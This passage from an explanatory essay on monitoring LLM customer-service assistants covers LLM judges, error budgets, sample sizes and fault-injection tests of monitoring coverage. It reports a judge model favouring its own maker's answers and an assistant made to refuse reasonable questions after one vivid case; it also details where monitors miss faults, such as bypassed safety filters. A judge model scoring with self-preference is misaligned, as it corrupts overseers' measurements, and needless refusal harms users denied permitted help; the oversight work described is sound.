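A judge can miss a failure for the same reason the service produced it. A judge given last year's returns policy as evidence will pass the 60-day answer, much as Wu's diagnostic tools failed along with the backups. The shop can avoid this by giving the judge the current policy database instead of the documents the assistant found.

Judges may also favour models from their own maker. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' rankings. Afrasyab found a smaller preference, but Buckley and colleagues found no consistent preference among their three commercial judges. Using a judge from another company is an easy precaution, though it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In the children's care evaluation,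 judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of different models did no better than the best single judge.

Automated judges also commonly miss omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs were good at noticing added or altered facts but could barely distinguish a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling a judge to check for completeness helped little, but detection partly recovered when the judge checked each fact in the original conversation separately. This is another reason to give a judge a list of required facts.

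Sometimes the judge detects a problem but the monitoring system doesn't raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues studied a food-ordering agent built by their own company, whose judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. Of those notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the basket, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice because nothing else fitted. None of the notes raised an alarm, because the engineers had connected the alarm only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but the alarm never went off, so no correction formula could have recovered the failure rate from the monitor's output.

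A judge's blind spots become more serious when a team uses it to improve the service. If the team tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, it may select a prompt whose errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge but only 13.1 according to another. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend testing each change on cases nobody used during development, with human assessors who don't know which version produced each answer.

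### When the judge changes

If an operator rents its judge, the provider can change it, just as a provider can change a rented model behind the service. If an update raises the specificity of the shop's judge from 95% to 97%, the flagged rate falls from 5.85% to 3.87%. The service then appears to fail a third less often, even though its answers are the same. If the shop still uses the old specificity to correct the flagged rate, it gets an impossible failure rate of −1.3%.

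Rhodes and Singer saw a model's compliance score move by about 0.22 when they swapped judges. Changing the judge's prompt can matter even more. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-taking systems in which new instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the same judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An operator should therefore record the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings with every score, and treat a change to any of them as a new judge. To find out whether a shift in scores came from the judge or the service, the operator can have the judge regrade a fixed set of human-graded answers. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the judge.

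### Dividing the work between judges and people

Hospitals face this problem across many tools at once. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that judges and other automatic measures screen output constantly and that people review the flagged cases. They also propose organising monitoring by capability, such as summarising or translating, because many tools rely on the same underlying model.

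Kellogg and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses one model in three tools, which summarise hospital stays, write up appointments and prepare discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes all three tools by shortening the input. A shop could do the same with its customer assistant and its staff assistant if both run on one model. It would still have to check the judge on each task, since Buckley and colleagues found that a judge could be strict on one kind of case and lenient on another. Kellogg and colleagues also say that judges need validation and continuing oversight, and that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

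Reviewers who see only the flagged cases never see what the judge missed. Abou Mrad and colleagues would add a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. The reviewers should not know the judge's verdict, because it could sway them. In a study of breast X-rays, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The shop can hide the verdict by mixing flagged and passed answers together and removing the judge's labels.

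These fresh grades can be used to estimate the failure rate without relying on old values of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose staff read 100 of the week's 585 flagged answers and find 15 bad ones, then read 200 of the 9,415 passed answers and find none. The estimate is 585 × 0.15 + 9,415 × 0, or about 88 bad answers in the week, close to the true 100. But a single bad answer among the 200 would have added about 47 to the estimate, so most of the uncertainty comes from the answers the judge passed.

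## What targets can be set, and how many answers must be checked?

To hold its assistant to a target, the furniture shop has to decide how many failures to accept and how many answers it must read to tell whether the assistant met the target.

### A budget for wrong answers

An error budget for behaviour has the same parts as one for downtime. The shop's might look like this:

- **Good answer:** every deadline, price and fee in it matches the policy in force that day.
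- **Period:** four weeks, in which the assistant gives 40,000 answers.
- **Target:** 99% of answers are good, which leaves a budget of 400 bad ones.
- **Response:** when the budget runs out, the shop stops changing the assistant, except to correct errors, until it meets the target again.

The response follows *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), Google's model policy for an imaginary mobile game. The policy exempts urgent repairs and security fixes from the freeze, and requires the team to formally review any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. For the shop, that would be more than 80 bad answers from one cause.

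A freeze makes sense at Google, where changes cause roughly 70% of outages, but it would help the shop less. The sofa answer was wrong because nobody had deleted the old policy, and a provider can change a rented model during a freeze. The shop might do better to send every question about returns to its staff until the answers are right. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for AI agents, lists four responses: sending an alert, freezing new versions, limiting the agent's traffic and cutting it off.

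Choosing the target is harder, because there is no accepted equivalent of 99.9% availability for correct answers. The specification, part of a toolkit that Microsoft (2026) released in April, allows 5% hallucinations by default. The toolkit's download page, PyPI's *Agent SRE*, gives an example target of under 1%. For the shop, the first target would allow 2,000 bad answers in four weeks, and the second fewer than 400.

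In *SLOs for Non-Deterministic AI Features*, Pan suggests measuring the service for two weeks and setting the target slightly below the result. If 94% of answers normally pass, the target might be 92%. A target set this way will reveal a deterioration, but it allows whatever errors the service already makes. The shop could instead base the target on the harm bad answers do. If a bad answer costs it £30 on average in refunds and staff time, a budget of 400 bad answers means accepting a loss of £12,000 every four weeks.

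### Estimating how much of the budget is left

Google can count every failed request, but the shop has to estimate. Suppose its staff grade 50 randomly chosen answers a day, or 1,400 in four weeks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual margin of error for a measured rate p in a sample of n answers:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If staff find 20 bad answers, the rate is 1.4% and the margin is about 0.6 points. The Wilson interval, a refinement of this method, is more accurate for rare failures. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free statistics package that includes it. Here the interval is 0.9% to 2.2%, or about 370 to 880 bad answers in the four weeks. The shop has probably exceeded its budget of 400, but it can't be sure.

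| Bad answers among the 1,400 | Has the shop kept within its budget? |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | Yes |
| 7 to 21 | Unclear |
| 22 or more | No |

The middle row is wide, so the shop should decide in advance what to do when the result falls there. It might freeze changes if the errors concern refunds and keep making them if the errors concern fabric colours. The table assumes the graders make no mistakes. If an LLM judge does the grading, its errors widen the middle row further.

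Engineers also watch the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the permitted one. At a burn rate of 3, the shop's assistant would get 3% of its answers wrong and use up the four-week budget in just over nine days. Pan recommends an alert at about that burn rate.

Microsoft's specification gets this calculation wrong. In its worked example, an agent with a 99.5% target fails 5 times in 100, so its burn rate should be 5% ÷ 0.5%, or 10. But the formula first divides the permitted rate by the number of seconds in 30 days, so it gives almost 26 million. Another example compares a count of failures with a budget expressed as a fraction, so one bad event exhausts the budget however many events there were. Anyone who uses software built to this draft should test it on made-up numbers first.

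With only 50 graded answers a day, chance can trigger an alert even when the service meets its target. Two bad answers in one day mean a burn rate of 4, but at least two will occur by chance on about 9% of days when the true rate is exactly 1%. Waiting for three bad answers reduces false alarms from one every 11 days to about one every ten weeks, but misses more real problems. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) quantifies this trade-off for a monitor that checks a conversation 67 times. Dividing the usual 5% allowance for false alarms among the 67 checks raised the smallest drop in accuracy that the monitor could reliably detect in one conversation from 24 points to 38.

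### How many clean answers show that failures are rare?

Suppose staff grade n answers and find nothing wrong. If each answer independently has a probability p of being bad, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

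| To show that the failure rate is below | Clean answers needed | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 20 months |

If staff find one bad answer among 3,000, the highest plausible failure rate rises to about 0.16%, and they would need to check roughly 4,740 answers in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. A service can also meet the target and still fail the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 answers in a row without a failure.

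The shop must also restart the count whenever it changes its prompt or model, because the earlier answers came from a different assistant. If it makes such changes every month and grades 50 answers a day, it can show an error rate below 0.1% only for rules that a program checks on every answer, such as refund deadlines.

The formula assumes that future cases will resemble the sample. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two trials of the British government's assistant, which answers questions using official guidance. Users made 508 attempts to trick it into giving harmful or inappropriate replies, and its safeguards stopped all of them. The formula puts the success rate of such attempts below 0.6%. But attackers change their methods, and a trick that nobody tried in the trials might work every time.

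### How many answers does it take to notice a rise?

To compare one period with the next, the shop needs enough answers in each to distinguish a real change from chance. If the failure rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the number needed per period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 answers.

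| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Graded answers per period | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 155 days |
| 2% | 2,300 | 46 days |
| 3% | 770 | 15 days |
| 5% | 280 (a rough figure, with so few failures) | 6 days |

In the 46 days it takes to detect a doubling, the assistant would give customers about 660 extra bad answers. If the shop already had enough old grades to treat the 1% as known, it would need only about 980 new grades, which would take 20 days.

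Comparing two versions before release is cheaper, because both can answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for any version, and comparing the answers question by question removes this source of noise. By the formula that Miller gives, pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. (The paper's own worked example puts the reduction at a third, but that is an arithmetic slip.)

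### Errors that come in groups

Wrong answers, like server failures, often come in bursts. One outdated page can make hundreds of answers wrong in a week. These bursts don't bias a sample if staff draw each answer at random from the week's total, but they do matter if staff draw 10 conversations a day and grade five answers in each, because a misunderstanding early in a conversation can make all five wrong.

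Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for the grouping of questions by passage. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. On another test, the factor was only 1.10. It is impossible to tell from a sample with no failures whether grouping has a large or small effect, because there are no failures to check for grouping.

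Random sampling can't predict future failure rates, either. Three thousand correct answers sampled in the spring show only that the assistant rarely failed then. If someone forgets to delete a page in June, the failure rate for returns questions could go from almost zero to 100% overnight.

### Checking risky answers more often

The shop can learn more from checking 50 answers a day if it chooses more of them from topics where errors are likely. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. They found that each model's failures clustered around a few inputs. For example, 82% of one model's failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

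A program learned which inputs caused failures and tested those more often. To correct for the extra failures this produces, each failure counts as P ÷ Q, where P is the input's normal probability and Q is its probability in the test. In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many runs as uniform sampling for the same precision.

Here is how the shop could use it. Of its 10,000 answers a week, 1,000 concern refunds and deadlines. Staff grade 350 answers, 175 from this risky group and 175 from the other 9,000, and find 14 bad answers in the first group and one in the second. Simply dividing 15 by 350 would give a failure rate of 4.3%, which is far too high. The correct estimate uses the weights:

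| Group | P | Q | Weight (P ÷ Q) | Bad answers | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and deadlines | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 4.6 |

The failure rate is 4.6 ÷ 350, or 1.3%. If the risky group actually contains 80 bad answers and the other group contains 20, this method is about as precise as grading 680 answers at random.

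That gain is much smaller than 156-fold. Kim and colleagues had the correct answer to every problem and could use a program to vary the inputs, while the shop has to guess which topics are risky. It should keep checking the other topics too, because the estimate can't reflect failures in a group that has no chance of being selected. The researchers guard against this by always including some ordinary sampling.

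### Counting harm as well as errors

A budget of 400 bad answers treats a wrong delivery fee and a wrongly refused refund as equal. *Evaluation Blindness* proposes failure budgets that take severity into account. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The permitted total depends on what the service is for:

| Type of use | Example | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
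|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Internal search | 20 |
| Experimental | Research prototypes | 100 |

In the paper's example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity failure, for a weighted total of 5. That is 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the budget, but the table lists 50% and the status "WARNING". Under the paper's own thresholds, 5% is healthy, and even 50% would only be "ELEVATED", since warnings begin at 80%. The same table has the right figure for a customer chatbot, so the formula is not the source of the error.

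With the correct figure, the budget looks lax. It allows the assistant 33 critical failures in a month, which could mean 33 people wrongly refused credit.

A more serious problem is that the formula divides the failures found by all requests, including those nobody checked. If the bank found the two failures by reviewing a random 1,000 requests, the best estimate is 5 weighted failures per 1,000, which is five times the budget. If the bank had reviewed nothing, the formula would have shown 0% of the budget used. An operator should divide by the number of answers it checked.

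Bajaj presents the strictest limit as consistent with the Basel standards for banks and with a threshold for customer harm under the FCA's Consumer Duty. But Bajaj quotes no failure rate from either, and the paper's reference for Basel is to a different law, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. The paper also does not derive the limits of 5 and 20 from any rule. They are one researcher's proposal, so a bank that adopted them could not attribute them to a regulator. The advice to agree on an acceptable failure rate with legal and product staff before choosing a model is sound whatever limits a bank uses.

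The weights need as much thought as the limits. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights violations at 1, 0.5 or 0.25 depending on severity, then multiplies the average weight by how often violations occur. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score as one that commits the mildest kind in 4%. In Bajaj's scheme, one critical failure counts as much as six low-severity ones, and in Rhodes and Singer's, breaking a "must" rule counts a little over three times as much as breaking a "should" rule. These ratios may suit a furniture shop but not a health insurer, because avoiding six mistakes about opening hours doesn't make up for an answer that leaves a customer with chest pain waiting until Thursday.

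### One score, separate targets or case by case

Some operators combine their measures into one composite score, which is convenient when a team has to choose between versions. Sometimes the choice of weights hardly matters. When Rhodes and Singer drew 10,000 random sets of weights for three measures, the ranking of the models never changed. They still decline to publish a composite, because they select measures that are nearly independent, and averaging them loses the information each one adds.

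In an average, a gain in one quality can also offset a loss in another. Suppose 98% of the shop assistant's answers are accurate and 88% have a suitable tone, for an average of 93%. A new version scores 94% for accuracy and 96% for tone, so the average rises to 95% even though the share of inaccurate answers has tripled from 2% to 6%.

A composite works better if an answer has to pass every test to count as good. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope and that 90% of its answers are accurate. If both figures apply to the same questions, about 79% of them get an accurate answer. That figure is more useful to someone with a question than either of the others or their average.

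Setting separate targets shows a team what needs fixing and lets it make trade-offs deliberately. The GOV.UK Chat team uses six criteria: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), each change should improve at least one criterion without compromising the others. The team also accepts slow answers, 10.7 seconds on average, for accuracy.

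But more targets produce more false alarms. If the shop tests six independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. Chandrahas compared nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant. The simplest correction divides the 5% by six. With it, the shop would need about 3,600 answers per period instead of 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

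For severe failures, operators can investigate each case instead of waiting to estimate a failure rate. A health insurer that finds one dangerous reply about chest pain has reason to act that day, even though no sample of practical size could measure how often such replies occur. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the failures of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

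Some operators express the same concern as a target of 100%. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls this the wrong reliability target for basically everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the exceptions. Microsoft's draft sets 100% as the default for policy compliance. That leaves an error budget of zero, which the draft treats as exhausted before any violation occurs. The operator would do better to write the rule as "investigate every violation", though this only works if somebody checks answers to find the violations. A team may also overreact to one vivid case by making the assistant refuse many reasonable questions.

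I would set a separate target for each type of common error, investigate each severe error individually, and use a composite score only to compare versions that meet all the targets.

### What an average can hide

A separate target for accuracy is still an average over topics. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organisation, asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports results that suggest accuracy below the official 90%, though from a much smaller sample. When the group asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would arise. But the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

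Both results could be right. If tax made up a tenth of all questions and the chatbot answered only 60% of those accurately, it would need to answer just over 93% of the rest accurately to average 90%. Someone who asks only about tax would then get much less accurate answers than the published figure suggests.

The same can happen to a group of users. About 8% of the furniture shop's requests are in Polish, so a random sample of 50 answers a day contains about four Polish ones. Even if all of them were good, staff would need 75 days to show that the failure rate in Polish is below 1%. If they grade 25 Polish answers and 25 others each day, they would need 12 days, and they can still calculate the overall rate by weighting each group by its share of requests.

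## How can an operator tell whether its monitoring works?

If the furniture shop's dashboard raises no alarm for a month, either the assistant has behaved well or the monitor has missed its mistakes. The food-ordering company's monitor missed mistakes, since reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of conversations that never set off its alarm.

A month without alarms is more reassuring when a monitoring system has higher detection coverage, which is the share of faults it catches. Suppose the assistant has a 50% chance of developing a fault in any given month. If the monitor catches 90% of faults, a month without alarms lowers the chance that there was one to about 9%. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still about 47%.

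An operator's records leave out the faults it missed, so it can't use them to work out what share of all faults its monitor catches. But it can deliberately cause some faults in a copy of the service and count how many the monitor catches. Engineers call this fault injection.

### Breaking a copy on purpose

Gaikwad defined the terms for such tests in the draft on terminology, and set out the procedure in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (2026). Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to a standards body called the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They are one author's proposals, not adopted standards. Both date from August 2026 and expire on 12 February 2027 unless Gaikwad updates them, and no newer version seems to have appeared. In August, the IETF's *Benchmarking Methodology (bmwg)* page listed five active documents that the benchmarking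 group had adopted. All five were about networks, and neither draft was among them. The drafts are also still rough. In the one on terminology, Gaikwad states that the companion draft on methods doesn't exist yet, although the two expire on the same day.

The test covers the whole monitoring system, including the sampling, the judge, the thresholds and the alerts, while the language model and everything around it stay fixed. A fault is a reversible change that moves some measured behaviour away from its normal level, by a known amount and at a known time. Gaikwad defines four classes:

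| Fault class | What changes | How the shop could cause it in a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal shift | The share of requests the service declines | Tell the assistant to decline questions about delivery |
| Groundedness degradation | The share of answers that the supplied documents don't support | Delete the instruction to rely on the shop's documents |
| Policy filter degradation | The share of answers that break a policy and still get out | Switch off the output filter |
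| Version-scoped degradation | Any of these, in one version of the model only | Make one of these changes only for requests that go to a new model |

Faults in a single version are easy to miss in overall metrics. If a tenth of requests go to a new model whose refusal rate is 20 percentage points higher than the old one's, the overall refusal rate rises by only two points.

None of the four classes quite fits the sofa answer, which was false even though a document supported it. The list can be extended, so the shop should add a class for outdated documents. It could put last year's returns policy back into the copy's database and see whether an alarm goes off.

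The drafts also distinguish faults by how they develop. A step fault arrives at full size, as when a provider replaces a model overnight. A ramp fault grows steadily from zero, as when pages go out of date one after another. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like the one in the decision system that skipped its lookups only under heavy load. A daily average can hide an intermittent fault. If traffic is even and the fault makes 12% of answers wrong for two hours a day, the day's failure rate rises by one percentage point.

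### One fault caught, nine missed

Detection latency is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm it causes. Suppose the shop tries two monitors on the same ten faults and leaves each fault running for up to 100 minutes. Monitor A catches one fault after two minutes and misses the other nine. Monitor B catches all ten, each after about 40 minutes.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
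| Average latency for the faults it caught | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Median time for all ten faults | More than 100 minutes | 40 minutes |

A looks 20 times as good as B on average latency alone, because A's nine misses have no latency and are left out of the average. Gaikwad therefore requires testers to report missed faults alongside the latency and forbids them to invent a time for a miss. I added the median in the last row. It needs no invented times, because it is enough to know that more than half of the faults were still undetected when the test ended.

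Coverage also depends on the size of the fault. Almost any refusal monitor would detect an assistant declining every request, so a coverage figure means little without the fault size. The detection threshold magnitude is the smallest fault that a monitor catches at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. To find it, testers start with one size that the monitor catches often enough and a smaller one that it doesn't, test the size halfway between, and keep halving the gap.

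Normal variation limits how small a fault monitoring can detect. The shop's assistant receives about 60 requests an hour and declines 6.7% of them, so chance alone gives the hourly refusal rate a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. Gaikwad treats a fault smaller than two standard deviations as indistinguishable from this noise. On an hourly chart, the refusal rate would have to almost double to pass that threshold. On a daily chart, a rise of about 1.3 points would be enough, but the shop would have to wait a day to see it.

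A monitor can catch more faults, and catch them sooner, just by raising more alarms. One that went off at random about once an hour would go off during 81% of faults lasting 100 minutes, without detecting anything. So the testers also count false detections, which are alarms during periods with no fault. They have to spend at least as long watching for these as they spend injecting faults, and decide beforehand what will count as an alarm.

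The full procedure is slow. It requires at least 20 trials for every combination of fault class, size, profile and level of traffic. Even a monitor that caught all 20 could plausibly miss up to 14% of such faults. Each trial must give the monitor at least 20 times its averaging period to detect the fault. If the shop's monitor uses daily averages, each trial in which it misses the fault takes at least 20 days. Gaikwad permits a shorter series for screening if the testers report what they cut.

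The results apply only to the setup that produced them. They depend especially on traffic, because a service with few requests takes longer to produce the answers a monitor needs to detect a change. So a shop can use the test to compare two settings of its own monitor, but not to compare its monitor with a bank's. The drafts also don't set a pass mark.

### The timeline of a real incident

Testers know exactly when an injected fault began. In a real incident, the beginning is often the hardest part to establish. Gaikwad (2026), in *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services*, names the stages of an incident so that operators can state which interval they measured. This third draft, from the same month, has the same provisional status. Here is how its main stages would apply if the shop's assistant began quoting the old returns policy:

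| Event | Meaning | At the shop (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | The behaviour first goes wrong | Unknown |
| Detection | A monitor produces a signal | Saturday 20 June, 2:00: a check flags a 60-day deadline |
| Notification | The news reaches someone responsible | Monday 22 June, 9:00: an employee opens the alert |
| Confirmation | The operator decides that the incident is real, and what kind it is | 11:00: the employee compares the answer with the current policy |
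| Mitigation | A change reduces the harm but leaves the cause in place | 11:30: a filter blocks answers that mention 60 days |
| Recovery | Customers get the intended behaviour again | 15:00: a new instruction gives the assistant the right deadline |
| Reversion | The operator has removed every temporary measure | 6 July, 15:00: the old page is gone, and so are the filter and the instruction |

The order of the stages can vary, and the operator may find the cause at any point or never. Confirmation is a separate stage because a signal can be ambiguous. For example, a rise in refusals may be a fault or the intended result of a stricter policy.

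To find the departure, the shop would need evidence from before anyone knew there was a problem, but operators often delete their logs before anyone notices one. In such cases, Gaikwad requires a report to give the time from departure to detection as "undetermined" rather than omit it, because a reader could mistake a missing figure for zero.

Monitoring doesn't detect some incidents. Air Canada seems to have learned of its chatbot's error from a screenshot Jake Moffatt sent, so the known timeline begins when he notified the airline.

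Many companies report their "mean time to repair", or MTTR. Gaikwad lists three intervals that go by this abbreviation, whose last letter can also stand for recover, restore, resolve or respond. For the shop's incident, they give very different results:

| Interval sometimes called MTTR | Length |
|---|---|
| Notification to mitigation | 2.5 hours |
| Notification to recovery | 6 hours |
| Recovery to reversion | 14 days |

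None of these figures includes the 55 hours when the alert sat unread, or the unknown time before the alert. If a better monitor detected the next such incident a week sooner, customers would get wrong answers for one week less, but all three could stay the same.

Worse coverage can even make the figures look better. Suppose the shop has ten incidents in a year. Five are obvious and take 2 hours each from notification to recovery, while five are subtle and take 20 hours each. The average is 11 hours. If the monitor then stops catching the subtle ones and nobody else reports them, the average falls to 2 hours, and the shop appears to have had half as many incidents. Losing incidents at random would leave the average about the same, so reported times don't always shorten when coverage falls, though Gaikwad writes as though they do. But the incidents a monitor misses are probably often the subtle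 ones, which also take longest to sort out.

An operator that publishes response times should therefore also publish an estimate of its monitoring coverage, or state that it has no estimate. It can estimate coverage by injecting faults, reviewing a sample of old answers, or comparing its alarms with outside reports. If customers reported eight incidents last year and the monitor had already flagged two of them, its coverage of customer-reported incidents was about 25%.

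### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of Gaikwad's procedure or measured the coverage and latency of a customer service's monitoring in this way. The nearest evidence, from researchers who planted faults in test systems, suggests that a monitor's coverage of planted faults can greatly overstate its coverage of real ones.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a failure detector on AI agents that extract values from datasheets. The researchers caused failures by withholding certain tools from the agents, and the detector caught all 32 with one model and all 21 with another. But its rules checked for the use of exactly those tools, so the paper describes this success as "by construction". An operator would get a similarly flattering result if the same person wrote the alarm rules and chose the faults used to test them.

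*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) measured how much a detector's catch rate depends on the faults used to test it. The detector learns patterns from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive, and flags tool results that break them. It caught 79.6% of the hidden faults in an existing benchmark. Someone who had not seen the detector's types of rule then wrote new faults based on Wu's catalogue of real incidents, and the detector caught about 46% of those. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, but only 6 of 27 in which the damage lay inside plausible text, as it would in last year's returns policy.

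The same detector flagged 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. Nobody has established how many of those responses were faulty, so the detector's coverage can't be calculated from this figure.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors that look for unusual patterns in an agent's steps. Depending on the dataset, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of injected loops, in which the agent repeats itself, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. In another 30 runs with no injected faults, 11 failed. The monitors caught one of the three fabrications among these failures, and even after recalibration they raised false alarms on 36% of the healthy runs. A five-line program that checked whether the agent had finished its answer caught all seven runs that had stopped early. These samples are very small, but an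 operator could add a similar check in an afternoon.

An injected fault may not have the intended effect. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds. The delayed runs ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than fault-free runs on the same input, because the agents' own working time varied so much. Under Gaikwad's procedure, testers have to measure each fault and repeat the trial if the fault's size is off by more than 10%.

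The researchers also asked language models to name the fault from the record of a run. The best model named the right type in 24.8% of faulty runs, and a bypassed safety filter was almost impossible to identify. This tested diagnosis, not live alarms, but it suggests the shop should not count on a model to recognise a disabled filter from the logs.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) is the closest study to a trial of continuous monitoring. Li inserted known changes into streams of graded answers from two public datasets. Li's monitor regularly has the judge regrade a fixed set of human-graded answers. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. Li also tried repeating a significance test after every new observation, which the paper calls standard industry practice. That method raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing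 had changed, and 16 of its 60 supposed detections came before the change. In another test, quality fell slightly on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the fall, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

A known decline can also expose a measure that moves the wrong way. In long conversations studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, while the similarity between repeated answers rose. An operator that used similarity as a sign of quality would have thought the service was improving. (Complete data on similarity were available for only one model.)

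Researchers who study changes in rented models already measure something like a threshold magnitude. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduces a benchmark of small, graded changes to models and reports a method that can detect a single step of extra training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests detectors on changes of various sizes and on live services. The shop can use such methods to detect that its provider has changed the model, but it still has to check whether the answers got worse.

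### Keeping the tests away from customers

An injected fault produces wrong, forbidden or needlessly unhelpful answers, so Gaikwad requires the faulty copy to be completely separate from the live service. Real customers must not be able to reach the copy, and nobody must be able to trigger a fault from the live service's controls. The results also need some protection, because an attacker could learn from a published threshold how much damage goes unnoticed.

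This separation makes the test less realistic. The shop can replay old customer questions to the copy, if its privacy rules allow it, but a recorded customer can't react to a new answer. When the assistant wrongly declines a request, a real customer might rephrase it or ask for a person, and the monitor might detect that reaction.

The shop can also test part of its monitoring on the live system by adding known bad answers to the grading queue. Customers never see these answers, and the shop removes them before calculating its failure rate. This tests the judge (which Wu also recommends sabotaging), the alarm and the staff, but it can't show whether the sampling would have picked up a real fault. If the shop adds a bad answer on a Friday evening and nobody opens the alert until Monday, it needs someone on call at weekends more than a better judge.

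## Should behavioural targets be promised to customers or required by law?

Once the furniture shop trusts its monitoring, it could promise customers its internal target of 99% good answers. Legislators could also require every shop to meet such a target. Either step would make the target an obligation, so the shop would owe somebody something when its assistant missed it.

### What contracts cover now

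Cloud software providers usually promise availability in their contracts, and they credit the customer's bill if too many requests fail in a month. Suppose the shop rents its model on these terms, with a promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed. The shop would get a credit for an hour-long outage but not for the sofa answer, because that request succeeded, even though the shop might have to refund the sofa.

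Some vendors now tie their prices to what an assistant achieves. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This falls far short of guaranteeing accuracy. The customer who read that there were 20 days left to return the sofa had no reason to ask for a person, so the shop would presumably still pay for that conversation. The pricing has the same weakness as the containment rate, and it gives the vendor a reason to keep customers away from staff.

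An accuracy guarantee would have to specify what counts as a correct answer, who grades the answers and how many they read. It would also need a rule for unclear results, such as the shop's 20 bad answers among 1,400, which are consistent with a true failure rate either above or below 1%. If a vendor had promised a rate of no more than 1%, both sides could claim to be right. Grading all 40,000 answers would settle the dispute, but at two minutes each it would take more than 1,300 hours every four weeks.

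### Courts already hold companies responsible

Companies can owe money for a chatbot's mistakes without having promised anything, as Air Canada found in 2024. Two German rulings from May 2026 explain why in more detail.

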